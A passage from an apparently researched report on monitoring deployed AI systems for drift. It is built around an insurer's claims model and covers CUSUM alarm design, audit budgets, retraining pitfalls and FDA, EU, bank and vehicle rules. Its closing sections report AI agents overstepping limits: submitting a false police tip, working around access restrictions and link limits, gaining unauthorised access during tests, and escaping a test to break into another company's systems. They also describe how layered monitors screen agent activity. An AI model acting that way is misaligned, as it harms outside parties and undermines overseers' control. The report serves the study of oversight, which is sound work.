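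A moving baseline can hide slow drift in a CUSUM, just as it can in tool records. If the error rate rises by 0.1 points a month and the insurer resets the baseline each month to the previous month's rate, the gap between the current rate and the baseline stays at 0.1 points. Detecting a gap that small would take about a million audits, or 27 years, so the baseline should stay at the validated 5% until revalidation.

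### Errors that come in clusters

CUSUM counts every audit as independent evidence. Suppose claims come in groups of three from the same event, and the model always gets all three right or all three wrong. Each group then counts three times, so a threshold of 10.5 offers only as much protection as 3.5 would with independent claims. The false-alarm interval falls from about 6 million audits to about 15,000, which is five months of audits, and the guarantee of one false alarm a year no longer holds.

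The simplest remedy is to count one audited claim per event. If the insurer can model the dependence, it can use the version Xie and colleagues describe, which calculates each step from the probability of each result given all earlier results. Otherwise, it can set the threshold by simulation, replaying whole weeks of past audits to keep the clusters intact.

### Hundreds of streams

The insurer may also want to know which branch or type of claim has changed. If it ran 200 separate alarms, each with one false alarm a year, it would get a false alarm roughly every two days. For signals that cost nothing to collect, such as the share of claims referred, raising each threshold by ln 200, or 5.3, keeps the total at one false alarm a year. The higher thresholds lengthen the first-order detection delay by about half.

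Audited errors are harder to monitor by branch, because 200 branches share 100 audits a day. Each branch gets one audit every two days, so detecting a rise to 8% in a single branch takes about 2,600 days. Only about 390 excess errors occur in that time, because each branch handles five claims a day. If the rate rises everywhere, a single alarm on all the audits detects it in 13 days, so the insurer should keep that alarm whatever else it monitors.

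The insurer could confirm the rise sooner by auditing suspicious branches more often. Halme and Koivunen describe a rule for monitoring one stream until its CUSUM score returns to zero or reaches the threshold, then moving to the next. If the insurer audited all five of a branch's daily claims, it would need about 260 days to confirm the rise instead of 2,600. It would still need its random sample of all claims to estimate the overall error rate.

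The best way to combine streams depends on how many of them change. Halme and Koivunen simulated 100 streams and found that methods designed for changes in a few streams were fastest when only one changed. A method that pooled weak evidence from all the streams became increasingly competitive when most of them changed.

When a monitor tracks several streams, its false discovery rate is the expected share of reported streams that haven't changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that any rule with a finite false-alarm interval has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. This worst case occurs when nothing has changed and the operator stops at the first alarm, because every reported stream is then a false discovery.

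They propose limiting "error over patience" instead, which is the error divided by the expected monitoring time. If an operator accepts a false discovery rate of q and monitors for an average of at most B steps before reporting, it sets the limit α at q/B. Suppose the insurer updates each branch's evidence total daily, accepts a rate of 10% and reports after 30 days on average. Then α is 1/300. To report one branch out of 200, its total must reach 200 × 300 = 60,000. To report ten branches together, each total must reach only 6,000.

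The method allows streams to depend on one another, provided each stream's total remains valid when the decision to stop uses information from all streams. In simulations with sudden changes, it reported more of the changed streams, and did so sooner, than a version of CUSUM adjusted for monitoring time.

### From tolerable harm to the number of audits

The insurer can choose its number of audits by starting from the loss it can accept:

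1. Convert the loss into errors. At £50 per misrouted claim, a limit of £50,000 allows 1,000 excess errors.
2. Choose the smallest rise that the alarm must catch within that limit.
3. Divide the allowed errors by the excess errors per day to get the total time available. A rise to 6% causes ten a day, which gives 100 days.
4. Subtract the wait for labels and the time needed to respond. If these take one day and five days, 94 days remain for detection.
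5. Decide how many false alarms staff can investigate. One a year makes γ equal to 365 times the daily number of audits.
6. Calculate ln γ / I and divide it by the days available for detection. Because γ depends on the number of audits, repeat the calculation until the answer settles.
7. Test the alarm on past audits, including clustered claims and a full year of seasons, and adjust the threshold.

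The table gives the results for four possible rises.

| Error rate after the change | Excess errors a day | Days available for detection | Audits needed a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 30 | 27 | 44 |
| 7% | 20 | 44 | 60 |
| 6% | 10 | 94 | 114 |
| 5.5% | 5 | 194 | 229 |

Smaller rises take more audits to detect, so the insurer would have to check every claim to catch every small rise. For rises below its chosen minimum, it has to rely on other defences, such as regular retraining.

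These steps assume that losses build up at a steady rate. If they compound, for example because fraudsters tell others about a weakness, the alarm needs to sound sooner. For this case, Halme and Koivunen describe a version of CUSUM that adds a small constant to every step. If the cost of delay grows by 0.1% with each audit, or about 10% a day, the constant is 0.001.

With its current 100 audits a day, the insurer would lose about £56,000 before dealing with a rise to 6%. It could stay within its limit by auditing 114 claims a day, or by accepting four false alarms a year instead of one, which would reduce the expected loss to about £49,000. The simulation in step 7 may show that fewer audits are enough, because the first-order formula overstates the delay for changes this small.

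## Responding to an alarm and keeping an approval valid

When the alarm sounds, the insurer knows that recent audits no longer fit an error rate of 5%. It doesn't yet know what has changed or how much harm the change is doing, and the right repair depends on the cause. So it should check the measurement, find out which claims are affected and judge the harm before it chooses a response. But if the harm could be irreversible, as when the model might be paying fraudsters, the insurer should lower the cap on automatic payments before investigating, since it can easily raise the cap again.

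### Checking the measurement

The audit may be at fault if new auditors apply a stricter standard. To check, current auditors can regrade 200 old claims without seeing the original verdicts. If the original auditors found ten misrouted claims and the current ones find the same ten plus six more, the standard has probably become stricter.

Claims can also contain damaged data. Guan and colleagues distinguish gradual shifts from anomalies such as missing or corrupted values, which can make a model fail suddenly while it still appears confident. A daily count of empty fields and impossible values will catch many of these anomalies.

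The insurer should then rerun its 2,000 held-out claims through the live system, with its current settings and databases. If the answers match those at validation, the system's behaviour probably hasn't drifted, and the most likely cause is a change in the claims or in their correct routes. If many answers differ, the cause is in the software, the settings or the supplier's model. With a language model, the insurer also has to allow for random variation between runs. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers to a radiology exam after several months, but that figure is hard to interpret without comparing two runs on the same day to see how much the answers vary by chance.

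The audits that set off an alarm tend to overstate the rise in the error rate, because an alarm is more likely when the audited claims happen to include unusually many errors. A fresh random sample gives a less biased estimate. If 40 of 500 newly audited claims are misrouted, the error rate is about 8%, with a 95% interval of 5.6% to 10.4%.

### Finding the affected claims and judging the harm

Suppose those 500 claims consist of 400 motor claims with 16 errors and 100 home claims with 24. The error rate for motor claims is still 4%, but the rate for home claims has risen from 9% to 24%. If only the mix had changed, the sample would contain more home claims, but the error rate for each type would be the same. The auditors read the 24 misrouted home claims and find that 15 are large burst-pipe claims that the model released but the new inspection rule sends to an adjuster.

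Searching many groups can produce false alarms, so the insurer should confirm its finding by auditing the next 50 large burst-pipe claims, which arrive within two days.

The average cost of a mistake can be misleading here. At £50 per misrouted claim, 30 extra mistakes a day cost £1,500. But if the insurer overpays uninspected burst-pipe claims by an average of £400, the same 30 mistakes cost £12,000 a day. Sending all 30 claims to adjusters, at £40 each, would cost only £1,200 a day. The insurer also has to decide whether to reopen the claims the model has already released, which number about 600 if the rule took effect 20 days ago.

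### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fallback to people | Staff have time for the affected claims | Capacity runs out quickly |
| Rollback to an earlier version | An update caused the problem | The old version may not suit current claims |
| Recalibration | Predicted risks are too high or too low, but the ranking is still good | It can't restore lost ranking ability |
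| Retraining | The correct routes have changed and there are enough new labels | The model can learn errors in the labels or lose old abilities |
| Narrower operating conditions | Software can recognise the affected claims on arrival | The model still handles any that the software misses |
| Withdrawal | The harm exceeds the benefit and no smaller step limits it | Someone else has to do all the work |

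The insurer should narrow the model's operating conditions the same day to exclude burst-pipe claims, and send those claims to adjusters. Rollback wouldn't help, because the earlier version wasn't trained on the new rule either. Withdrawal would be excessive. If the model normally refers 150 of 1,000 daily claims to adjusters, withdrawing it would send them all 1,000, more than six times their usual load.

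Rollback suits faults like those in Claude Code, where the supplier's own changes caused the decline. The operator of an agent also needs dated copies of the agent's stored notes, because restoring the model does not repair any damaged notes.

### How retraining can go wrong

Once adjusters are handling the burst-pipe claims, the insurer can relabel its old examples and retrain. The main danger is training on labels that the old model influenced. Suppose again that the model refers 80% of the claims that need an adjuster, and that staff read only the referred claims. The insurer's records then list "release" as the correct route for every other claim, including the 20% that the model missed. A new model trained on these records will learn to release similar claims.

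If each new model finds 80% of the claims that its records mark for referral, successive models send adjusters 80%, then 64%, then 51% of the claims that need one. Each model still scores 80% when tested on its records. The insurer can avoid this by training and testing on randomly selected claims, audited by people who don't see how the model routed them.

Similarly, a medical model retrained on the outcomes of patients saved by earlier warnings may learn that patients like them need no warning.

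Retraining can also erase useful knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Guan and colleagues warn that an updated medical model may get worse at rare conditions or particular groups of patients, including future patients who resemble the older cases. If an insurer retrained its model in September on three months of summer claims, the model could become less accurate on frozen pipes just before winter. Guan and colleagues list remedies that include mixing old examples into the new training data, penalising large changes to the model, and keeping its most important parts fixed.

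Each retrained model also needs fresh test claims, and even careful retraining can't get below the error floor that continuing drift imposes.

### Why a repair can void an approval

An approval covers only the version that the maker tested, so a maker who repairs a declining model by retraining it may have to apply for a new approval. This creates a bad incentive, because the maker may keep the existing approval by leaving the model alone.

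The US medical regulator can approve planned changes to a learned system in advance, the EU exempts some planned changes from reassessment, and US bank supervisors leave most of the judgement to the bank.

### The US plan for changing medical devices

A maker generally needs a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan allows the FDA to approve such changes before the maker develops them. The agency proposed the idea for AI devices in 2019, and Congress put it into law in December 2022. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), sets out the details, and the current edition dates from August 2025.

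A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It states whether software or people will make the change, whether all devices will get it or only some, and how often updates will come.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It links every planned change to a test, with the pass mark fixed in advance.
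- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific, testable changes. Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same patient population, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup for which the maker had too little data. The device must keep its intended use. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, which helps to catch models that work well only at the training sites.

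The FDA will also consider plans that let software update a model automatically. It treats these as more complex and suggests that makers limit how far the updates can go.

If an update can't meet a pass mark, the maker can't release it under the plan. A significant change that isn't in the plan, or doesn't follow its protocol, will probably need a new application. If the maker deviates from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek its seizure or a court injunction. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application.

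Another rule limits gradual loosening. Many devices get clearance by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under that plan. A changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application. The earlier version is therefore a fixed baseline, like the insurer's.

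Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture usable ultrasound images of the heart, is an early example of an authorised device with a predetermined change control plan for future modifications. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and singled out the maker's use of such a plan in its 2021 action plan for AI devices. The FDA's rules for this type of device require a protocol that includes the measures, pass marks and methods for testing future changes.

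A plan permits repairs, but someone still has to notice when the device needs one. The 2024 guidance includes real-world monitoring in the protocol only where applicable, but the law lets the FDA require makers to notify it if a device doesn't work as intended under its plan. In September 2025, the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which events should trigger a reassessment. The request created no new duties. The FDA's draft *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* proposes a policy on such plans for medical devices more generally.

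### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) puts its main duties on providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, and on deployers, who use it. The strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. Routing motor and home claims isn't listed as high-risk, so the insurer's model would probably fall outside these rules.

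Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A provider who finds that a system no longer complies must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

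The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial.

This resembles the FDA's approach, except that the FDA must approve a medical device maker's planned changes in advance. For most of the uses listed as high-risk, providers carry out the assessment themselves, so no outside body has to approve the changes they plan.

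Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. If the insurer's model were high-risk and updated itself using records of its own releases, it would create the kind of loop the article is meant to prevent.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has delayed the start dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that obligations for the listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay is meant to allow technical standards and guidelines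 to be ready first.

Systems already on the market when the obligations start will generally be subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. This gives providers another reason to leave an old system unchanged, even if its performance has started to decline.

### US bank guidance

Banks have long had guidance on model risk, the harm that can follow from relying on a model's output. The Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies issued the current version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011.

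It describes monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. If results keep falling outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. It may also apply an overlay, which is a correction to the model's output, such as a rule sending every large burst-pipe claim to an adjuster. Banks should also monitor models they buy from vendors, even if the vendor won't share the code or data. If a bank must use a model before completing validation, sound practice includes limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

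The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and failing to follow it won't by itself lead to supervisory criticism. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

The guidance excludes generative AI and agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, repeats this exclusion in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and plans to ask for information on how banks use these systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must sort out many concerns about agents on their own. The criticism is reasonable, because agents can drift when their notes, tools or prompts change, as well as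 when customers or markets do.

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* explains that the framework covers fallback processes, kill switches, customer compensation, and whether human reviewers have enough time and authority to stop an action. It also covers systems that keep running while doing the wrong thing, which an ordinary check for outages would miss.

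According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises in its framework that a single validation may not be enough for systems that change through model updates, prompt changes or vendors' modifications. Steptoe adds that giving an agent new permissions can change its risk even if the model stays the same. For example, a claims agent that drafts letters poses more risk once it can make payments. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

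### Automated vehicles

The EU AI Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to vehicle law. Under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, makers of fully automated vehicles must manage safety throughout a vehicle's life, monitor vehicles on the road and report safety-relevant events to the approval authorities. UN Regulation 156 requires makers to assess, before releasing a software update, whether it affects any system covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the maker may need an extension or a new approval.

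The United States relies more on crash reports. In June 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration amended its standing order on automated driving to give companies five days to report the most serious crashes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government itself to monitor how authorised vehicles perform, but the government planned to bring the full system into effect only in the second half of 2027.

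Crash reports measure harm directly, but they reveal drift slowly. Suppose a fleet has one reportable crash per million miles and the rate doubles. By the first-order formula, an alarm set to average one false alarm per 100 million miles would take about 12 million miles to detect the change. By then, the fleet would have had about 24 crashes instead of 12. Makers therefore also need earlier signals, such as sudden braking or requests for human help.

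### How the rules compare

| Rules | Fixed in advance | Who has to notice drift | What triggers a new review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA change plans | Permitted changes, tests and pass marks | The maker, as far as its plan and other duties require | A significant change outside the plan or its protocol |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended purpose, monitoring plan and any planned changes | The provider, with help from deployers | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose |
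| US bank guidance | The bank's own policy and thresholds | The bank, including for bought-in models | The bank's judgement that performance has strayed too far |
| EU and UN vehicle rules | The approved vehicle type and its software | The maker | An update that affects an approved system |

Only the bank guidance treats declining performance as a reason in itself to reconsider a model's validation. Under the other rules, the need for a new approval depends mainly on whether the maker has changed the system. Concept drift can make an unchanged model unsafe, so those rules rely on required monitoring to catch it. The bank guidance addresses drift better but has the least legal force.

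### Whether organisations meet these duties

There is little direct evidence. The EU's high-risk obligations haven't started, so nobody has a record of complying with them. The bank guidance is new and unenforceable, and the FDA's plans cover changes that makers may choose not to make.

Guan and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 commercial AI products for radiology, of which 64 had no peer-reviewed evidence. That figure doesn't measure monitoring after release, but a maker without a sound baseline will struggle to recognise drift.

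Bank examiners are still gathering information. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* carried a June 2026 Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that supervisors were asking about vendors, contingency plans and kill switches. By October, they were also asking how banks monitor AI agents and shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A cybersecurity specialist at the accountancy firm Grant Thornton told Reuters that banks often adopt AI faster than they can put controls in place, but this reporting doesn't show how many banks would pass an examination of those controls.

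### Cost and changes that escape review

Makers may object that repeated testing costs too much. An FDA plan removes the wait for a new review, but the maker still has to produce and keep the evidence it would otherwise have submitted. Reading a full file costs the insurer £40, so 2,000 new labels cost £80,000, or £960,000 a year if repeated for monthly updates.

Labelling only the claims on which the old and new versions disagree costs less. Suppose both run on 10,000 recent claims and choose different routes for 400. Each claim has only two possible routes, so exactly one version is right on each of the 400. If the new version is right on 260 and the old one on 140, the new version's error rate is 1.2 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of 0.4 points. Labelling the 400 claims costs £16,000. The labels measure only the difference between the versions' error rates, so the insurer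 still needs a random sample to estimate either version's error rate.

Some changes go unreviewed because the operator never learns of them. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that vendors may add AI functions or modify underlying models without any change to their contracts. A vendor may also depend on another company's model, in which case the bank has no contract with the firm that changes it. Contracts can require notice, but a vendor may consider a change too small to mention. The insurer should therefore rerun its fixed test claims on a schedule as well as after announced updates.

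Other changes go unnoticed because each is small. Ten updates could raise the error rate from 5% to 10% by adding 0.5 percentage points each, so the insurer should compare every update with the originally approved version.

### A change plan for the claims model

The insurer can borrow the FDA's structure even though its model isn't a medical device. Its plan would fix these limits before launch:

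| Event | Limit or test |
| --- | --- |
| Recalibration | At least 1,000 randomly audited claims from current conditions |
| Retraining, at most once a quarter | No more than 110 errors on 2,000 fresh random claims, and no more than 100 on 1,000 fresh home claims |
| Any new version | At most 0.5 percentage points worse than the originally approved version on 10,000 recent claims, after allowing for the margin of error |
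| Home claims exceed 40% of the total | Revalidation on the new mix |
| A routing rule changes for more than 1% of claims | Those claims go to adjusters until a retrained version passes |
| A new type of insurance, input, supplier's model or permission | Full validation before use |
| An alarm | Measurement checked within one day, affected claims found within three, response in place within five |

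A new version first runs beside the old one for 20 days without routing any claims. The usual 100 audits a day supply the 2,000 fresh labels at no extra cost, because the right route for a claim doesn't depend on which model suggested it. About 400 of the audited claims will be home claims, so auditors need to read about 600 more home claims, at a cost of £24,000.

The limit of 110 errors keeps the top of the 95% interval at 6.5%, the highest error rate the insurer will tolerate. A version with a true error rate of 6.5% would pass only about 4% of the time. Even a good version, with a true rate of 5%, would fail about one time in seven, and the insurer would have to keep using the old one while it collected another sample. Home claims trigger revalidation at 40% because the expected error rate is then 6%, which is still below the 6.5% maximum.

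The insurer should keep the previous version ready to run for at least 90 days and practise switching back to it every quarter. The rule on routing changes would have prevented all the burst-pipe losses, because the insurer knew in advance when its own rule would take effect.

Someone outside the team that retrains the model should approve any change to these numbers. Otherwise, a team whose new version made 115 errors could raise the limit to 120.

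## How organisations monitor deployed systems in practice

Few organisations publish what their monitoring finds. Evidence about everyday practice comes mainly from workshops, a small survey and the reports AI developers write after something goes wrong.

### What practitioners told NIST

The broadest account is NIST's report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report divides monitoring into six kinds, shown here with examples from the insurer.

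| Kind of monitoring | Question | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Error rate on audited claims |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Failed searches of the repair-cost database |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | How often adjusters accept a route without reading the file |
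| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Claim files with hidden instructions to the agent |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Use of claimants' personal data |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Longer waits for some groups of customers |

Drift comes under functionality. Rao and colleagues class its detection as a barrier, meaning a known obstacle, and NIST also highlights it in its summary of the report. One workshop participant asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and another asked how to monitor drift when operators act quickly on what they find. The second question is hard because, if the insurer sends burst-pipe claims to adjusters on the day an alarm sounds, the model's error rate on its remaining claims falls even though the model has not improved.

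Participants also said they lacked correct labels, agreed baselines and thresholds for action. A CUSUM on audited errors needs all three, so an organisation without them cannot use the method even if it knows how.

The report raises questions about how often to monitor systems but doesn't answer them. Participants asked how often to re-evaluate a system, whether monitoring should follow the calendar or respond to particular events, and whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous. A paper that Rao and colleagues reviewed also raises the question of what should trigger a new evaluation. The insurer calculated its number of daily audits from the loss it could accept, the cost of a mistake and the smallest rise it wanted to catch. An organisation can't do that calculation without estimating what its mistakes cost.

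Responsibility is just as unsettled. Participants asked who should monitor, who should repair a fault and who has the authority to act on a finding. They also complained that outside evaluations are often one-off. The EU AI Act settles part of the question of responsibility for some systems by dividing duties between providers and deployers, but a claims agent may depend on a model from one company, software from another and a database from a third.

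Participants' most general complaint was that they had no trusted guidelines for choosing methods, no vetted list of tools and no agreed procedure for responding to anomalies. Part of the difficulty is that the right measures depend on how a system is used. Rao and colleagues also cite a suggestion that suitable methods may already exist in research under other names. That is plausible for drift, since CUSUM is more than 70 years old and was not designed for AI.

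The workshops can show what practitioners find difficult, but not how many have each problem. NIST chose whom to invite to the two smaller workshops, and its staff worked from notes rather than recordings. The report puts total attendance at over 250, although its counts for the three workshops add up to 216. Its literature review stopped at June 2025, so it omits more than a year of work on agents.

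### Where the 48% figure comes from

Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey*, sponsored by Pacific AI, found that 48% of organisations monitor their AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. Several articles cite this finding, and MultiLingual's *Pacific AI Releases 2025 AI Governance Survey Results* presents the survey as Pacific AI's.

Gradient Flow collected 351 responses online between 14 February and 29 May 2025. It recruited people through its own newsletter, Pacific AI's newsletter, industry partners and advertisements. Of the respondents, 91% worked for organisations with operations in the United States, and 43% held leadership positions. About a third came from organisations with 500 or fewer employees. Gradient Flow then dropped respondents whose organisations had no active interest in generative AI, which left 316.

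The 48% may be too high for organisations in general, because people who read AI newsletters and volunteer for a survey on governance probably take more interest in it than most. A random sample of 316 would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, but this sample was not random.

It is also unclear which systems the respondents had in mind. About 152 respondents (48% of 316) reported monitoring, but only 30% of organisations, or about 105 at most, had generative AI in production. Some of those 152 must therefore have meant other kinds of AI, or monitoring they had prepared but not yet needed. The survey also combined accuracy, drift and misuse in one item, so a company that only logs misuse could have said yes. For this reason, the survey can't show how many organisations compare current behaviour with a validation baseline.

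The figure for small companies is less certain still. Gradient Flow gives it as 9% in its key findings and 29% in its conclusion.

Some later articles reversed the result. IoT For All and Dataversity both state that 48% of organisations do *not* monitor their systems. This makes little difference to the overall figure, since the correct share is 52%. But IoT For All adds that the number drops to 9% among small firms, which would mean that 91% of them do monitor.

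The survey suggests why monitoring gets neglected. When asked what held back AI governance, 45% of respondents (and 56% of technical leaders) named pressure to get products to market quickly, 34% named a lack of budget and 33% a lack of knowledge.

### What suppliers advise, and whether it scales

Cloud suppliers publish instructions for customers who run agents, such as the AWS guidance described earlier on building a baseline from two to four weeks of an agent's activity. AWS sells storage and monitoring services that customers could use to follow this advice. The guidance isn't evidence of how many customers follow it or whether those who do find faults sooner. Two to four weeks is also too short to capture a normal year in a seasonal business.

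Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that the infrastructure for this kind of monitoring is not yet mature. They give three main reasons why a bank would struggle to monitor agents that check new clients' identities and credit histories.

Recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call is expensive for the bank. The records are also divided among companies that don't share them. In the insurer's case, the model's supplier would hold some of the records, the database vendor others, and the insurer the payments. Rao and colleagues found the same problem among developers, who often don't know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them.

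The third reason is that people have to review what automatic checks flag. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of cybersecurity, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. In a bank, the reviewer also needs the expertise to tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one.

Even a low error rate can produce many false alerts. Suppose the insurer's agent takes 40 steps on each of 1,000 claims a day, and an automatic checker wrongly flags 0.5% of steps. Staff then receive 200 false alerts a day, which take about 33 hours to review at ten minutes each. If the agent also takes five harmful steps a day and the checker catches them all, only about one alert in 40 is real.

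Srikumar and Nguyen's remedy is to monitor most heavily where the risk is greatest. If only 2,000 of the agent's 40,000 daily steps move money or change records, checking just those would produce ten false alerts a day, which would take less than two hours to handle. The insurer would no longer detect drift in the other steps, such as a gradual decline in requests for photographs, so it should also keep a random sample of complete runs.

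They also recommend sampling, and cite network monitors that log one data packet in every thousand. This suits a network carrying billions of packets, but it would leave the insurer with one claim a day. By the first-order formula, an alarm set to allow one false positive a year would then take about two years to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%.

Their own evidence suggests that the computing needed may shrink faster than the other two obstacles. Anthropic reduced the extra computing needed for one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a full analysis only on what it flagged. A similar arrangement could reduce the number of steps needing close analysis, but people would still have to judge the final alerts, and the insurer would still lack access to another company's records.

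Organisations can combine monitoring with restrictions on what agents can do. An agent that cannot make payments needs no payment monitor, which leaves reviewers more time to check its other actions. Some people would rather restrict agents than monitor them, but Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only against failures that someone predicted.

### A false police tip found after ten weeks

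AI developers have published the most detailed cases. These mostly concern tests and training runs rather than systems that customers are using, but the problem of noticing what an agent has done is the same.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged the impact of these cases to be minimal.

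Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages when, on 18 July 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form claiming to have information about a case. According to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. The site had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

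This account does not show drift, because there is no evidence that the model previously avoided submitting such forms. The model's instructions are a more likely explanation. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

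The distinction affects which monitor could have helped. An alarm that compares current behaviour with a baseline will not trigger if the agent has been submitting forms at the same rate since the first day. Catching this fault required a check on each action, or a rule that blocked form submissions altogether. An insurer likewise needs one monitor for changes in ordinary performance and another for actions that are unacceptable even once.

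Anthropic shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off Claude's internet access during all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Few descriptions of revalidation include checking the monitor, but if an agent was approved partly because it would be monitored, it no longer operates under the approved conditions when the monitoring doesn't work.

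Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, and is modifying Claude's training to reduce this. The retrained model will need to be tested again, because training it to give up sooner may also make it abandon tasks that it used to finish properly.

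### Counts from a search of old records

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some of the few published counts. It assesses four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

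Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run. It had used an AI agent to choose which transcripts to scan, but the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January.

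The company then searched 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe.

These numbers don't give a false-alarm rate, because the first stage looked for internet access and many of the flagged transcripts may have contained it. There are too many transcripts for people to review. If the second stage had wrongly flagged only one in 1,000, staff would have had 9,200 to read. Using Claude to review Claude also has a weakness, since Bhardwaj and colleagues found that copies of a model often fail on the same tasks. Anthropic could test for this by hiding known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many Claude finds.

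A monitor can't detect problems in transcripts it never receives, so the insurer should also take a simpler precaution and check every day that the number of agent runs in its logs matches the number of claims the agent handled.

### What faster detection costs

OpenAI has published figures for delay and cost. It expanded its monitoring after its agents escaped from a security test in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

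OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automatic layers followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how they work. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, screen most traffic first. An AI reviewer then examines the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. The riskiest traffic, from frontier training runs and the company's internal use of its programming agent Codex, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. The reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its history. OpenAI is moving towards a maximum of 30 minutes between checks.

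The system also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes have cleared. Like the insurer's random audits, this sample lets OpenAI estimate how many problems the probes miss, which it could not otherwise do. If the sample contained three real problems, about 60 would have got past the probes in total, although with so few cases the true number could be anywhere from about 12 to 175.

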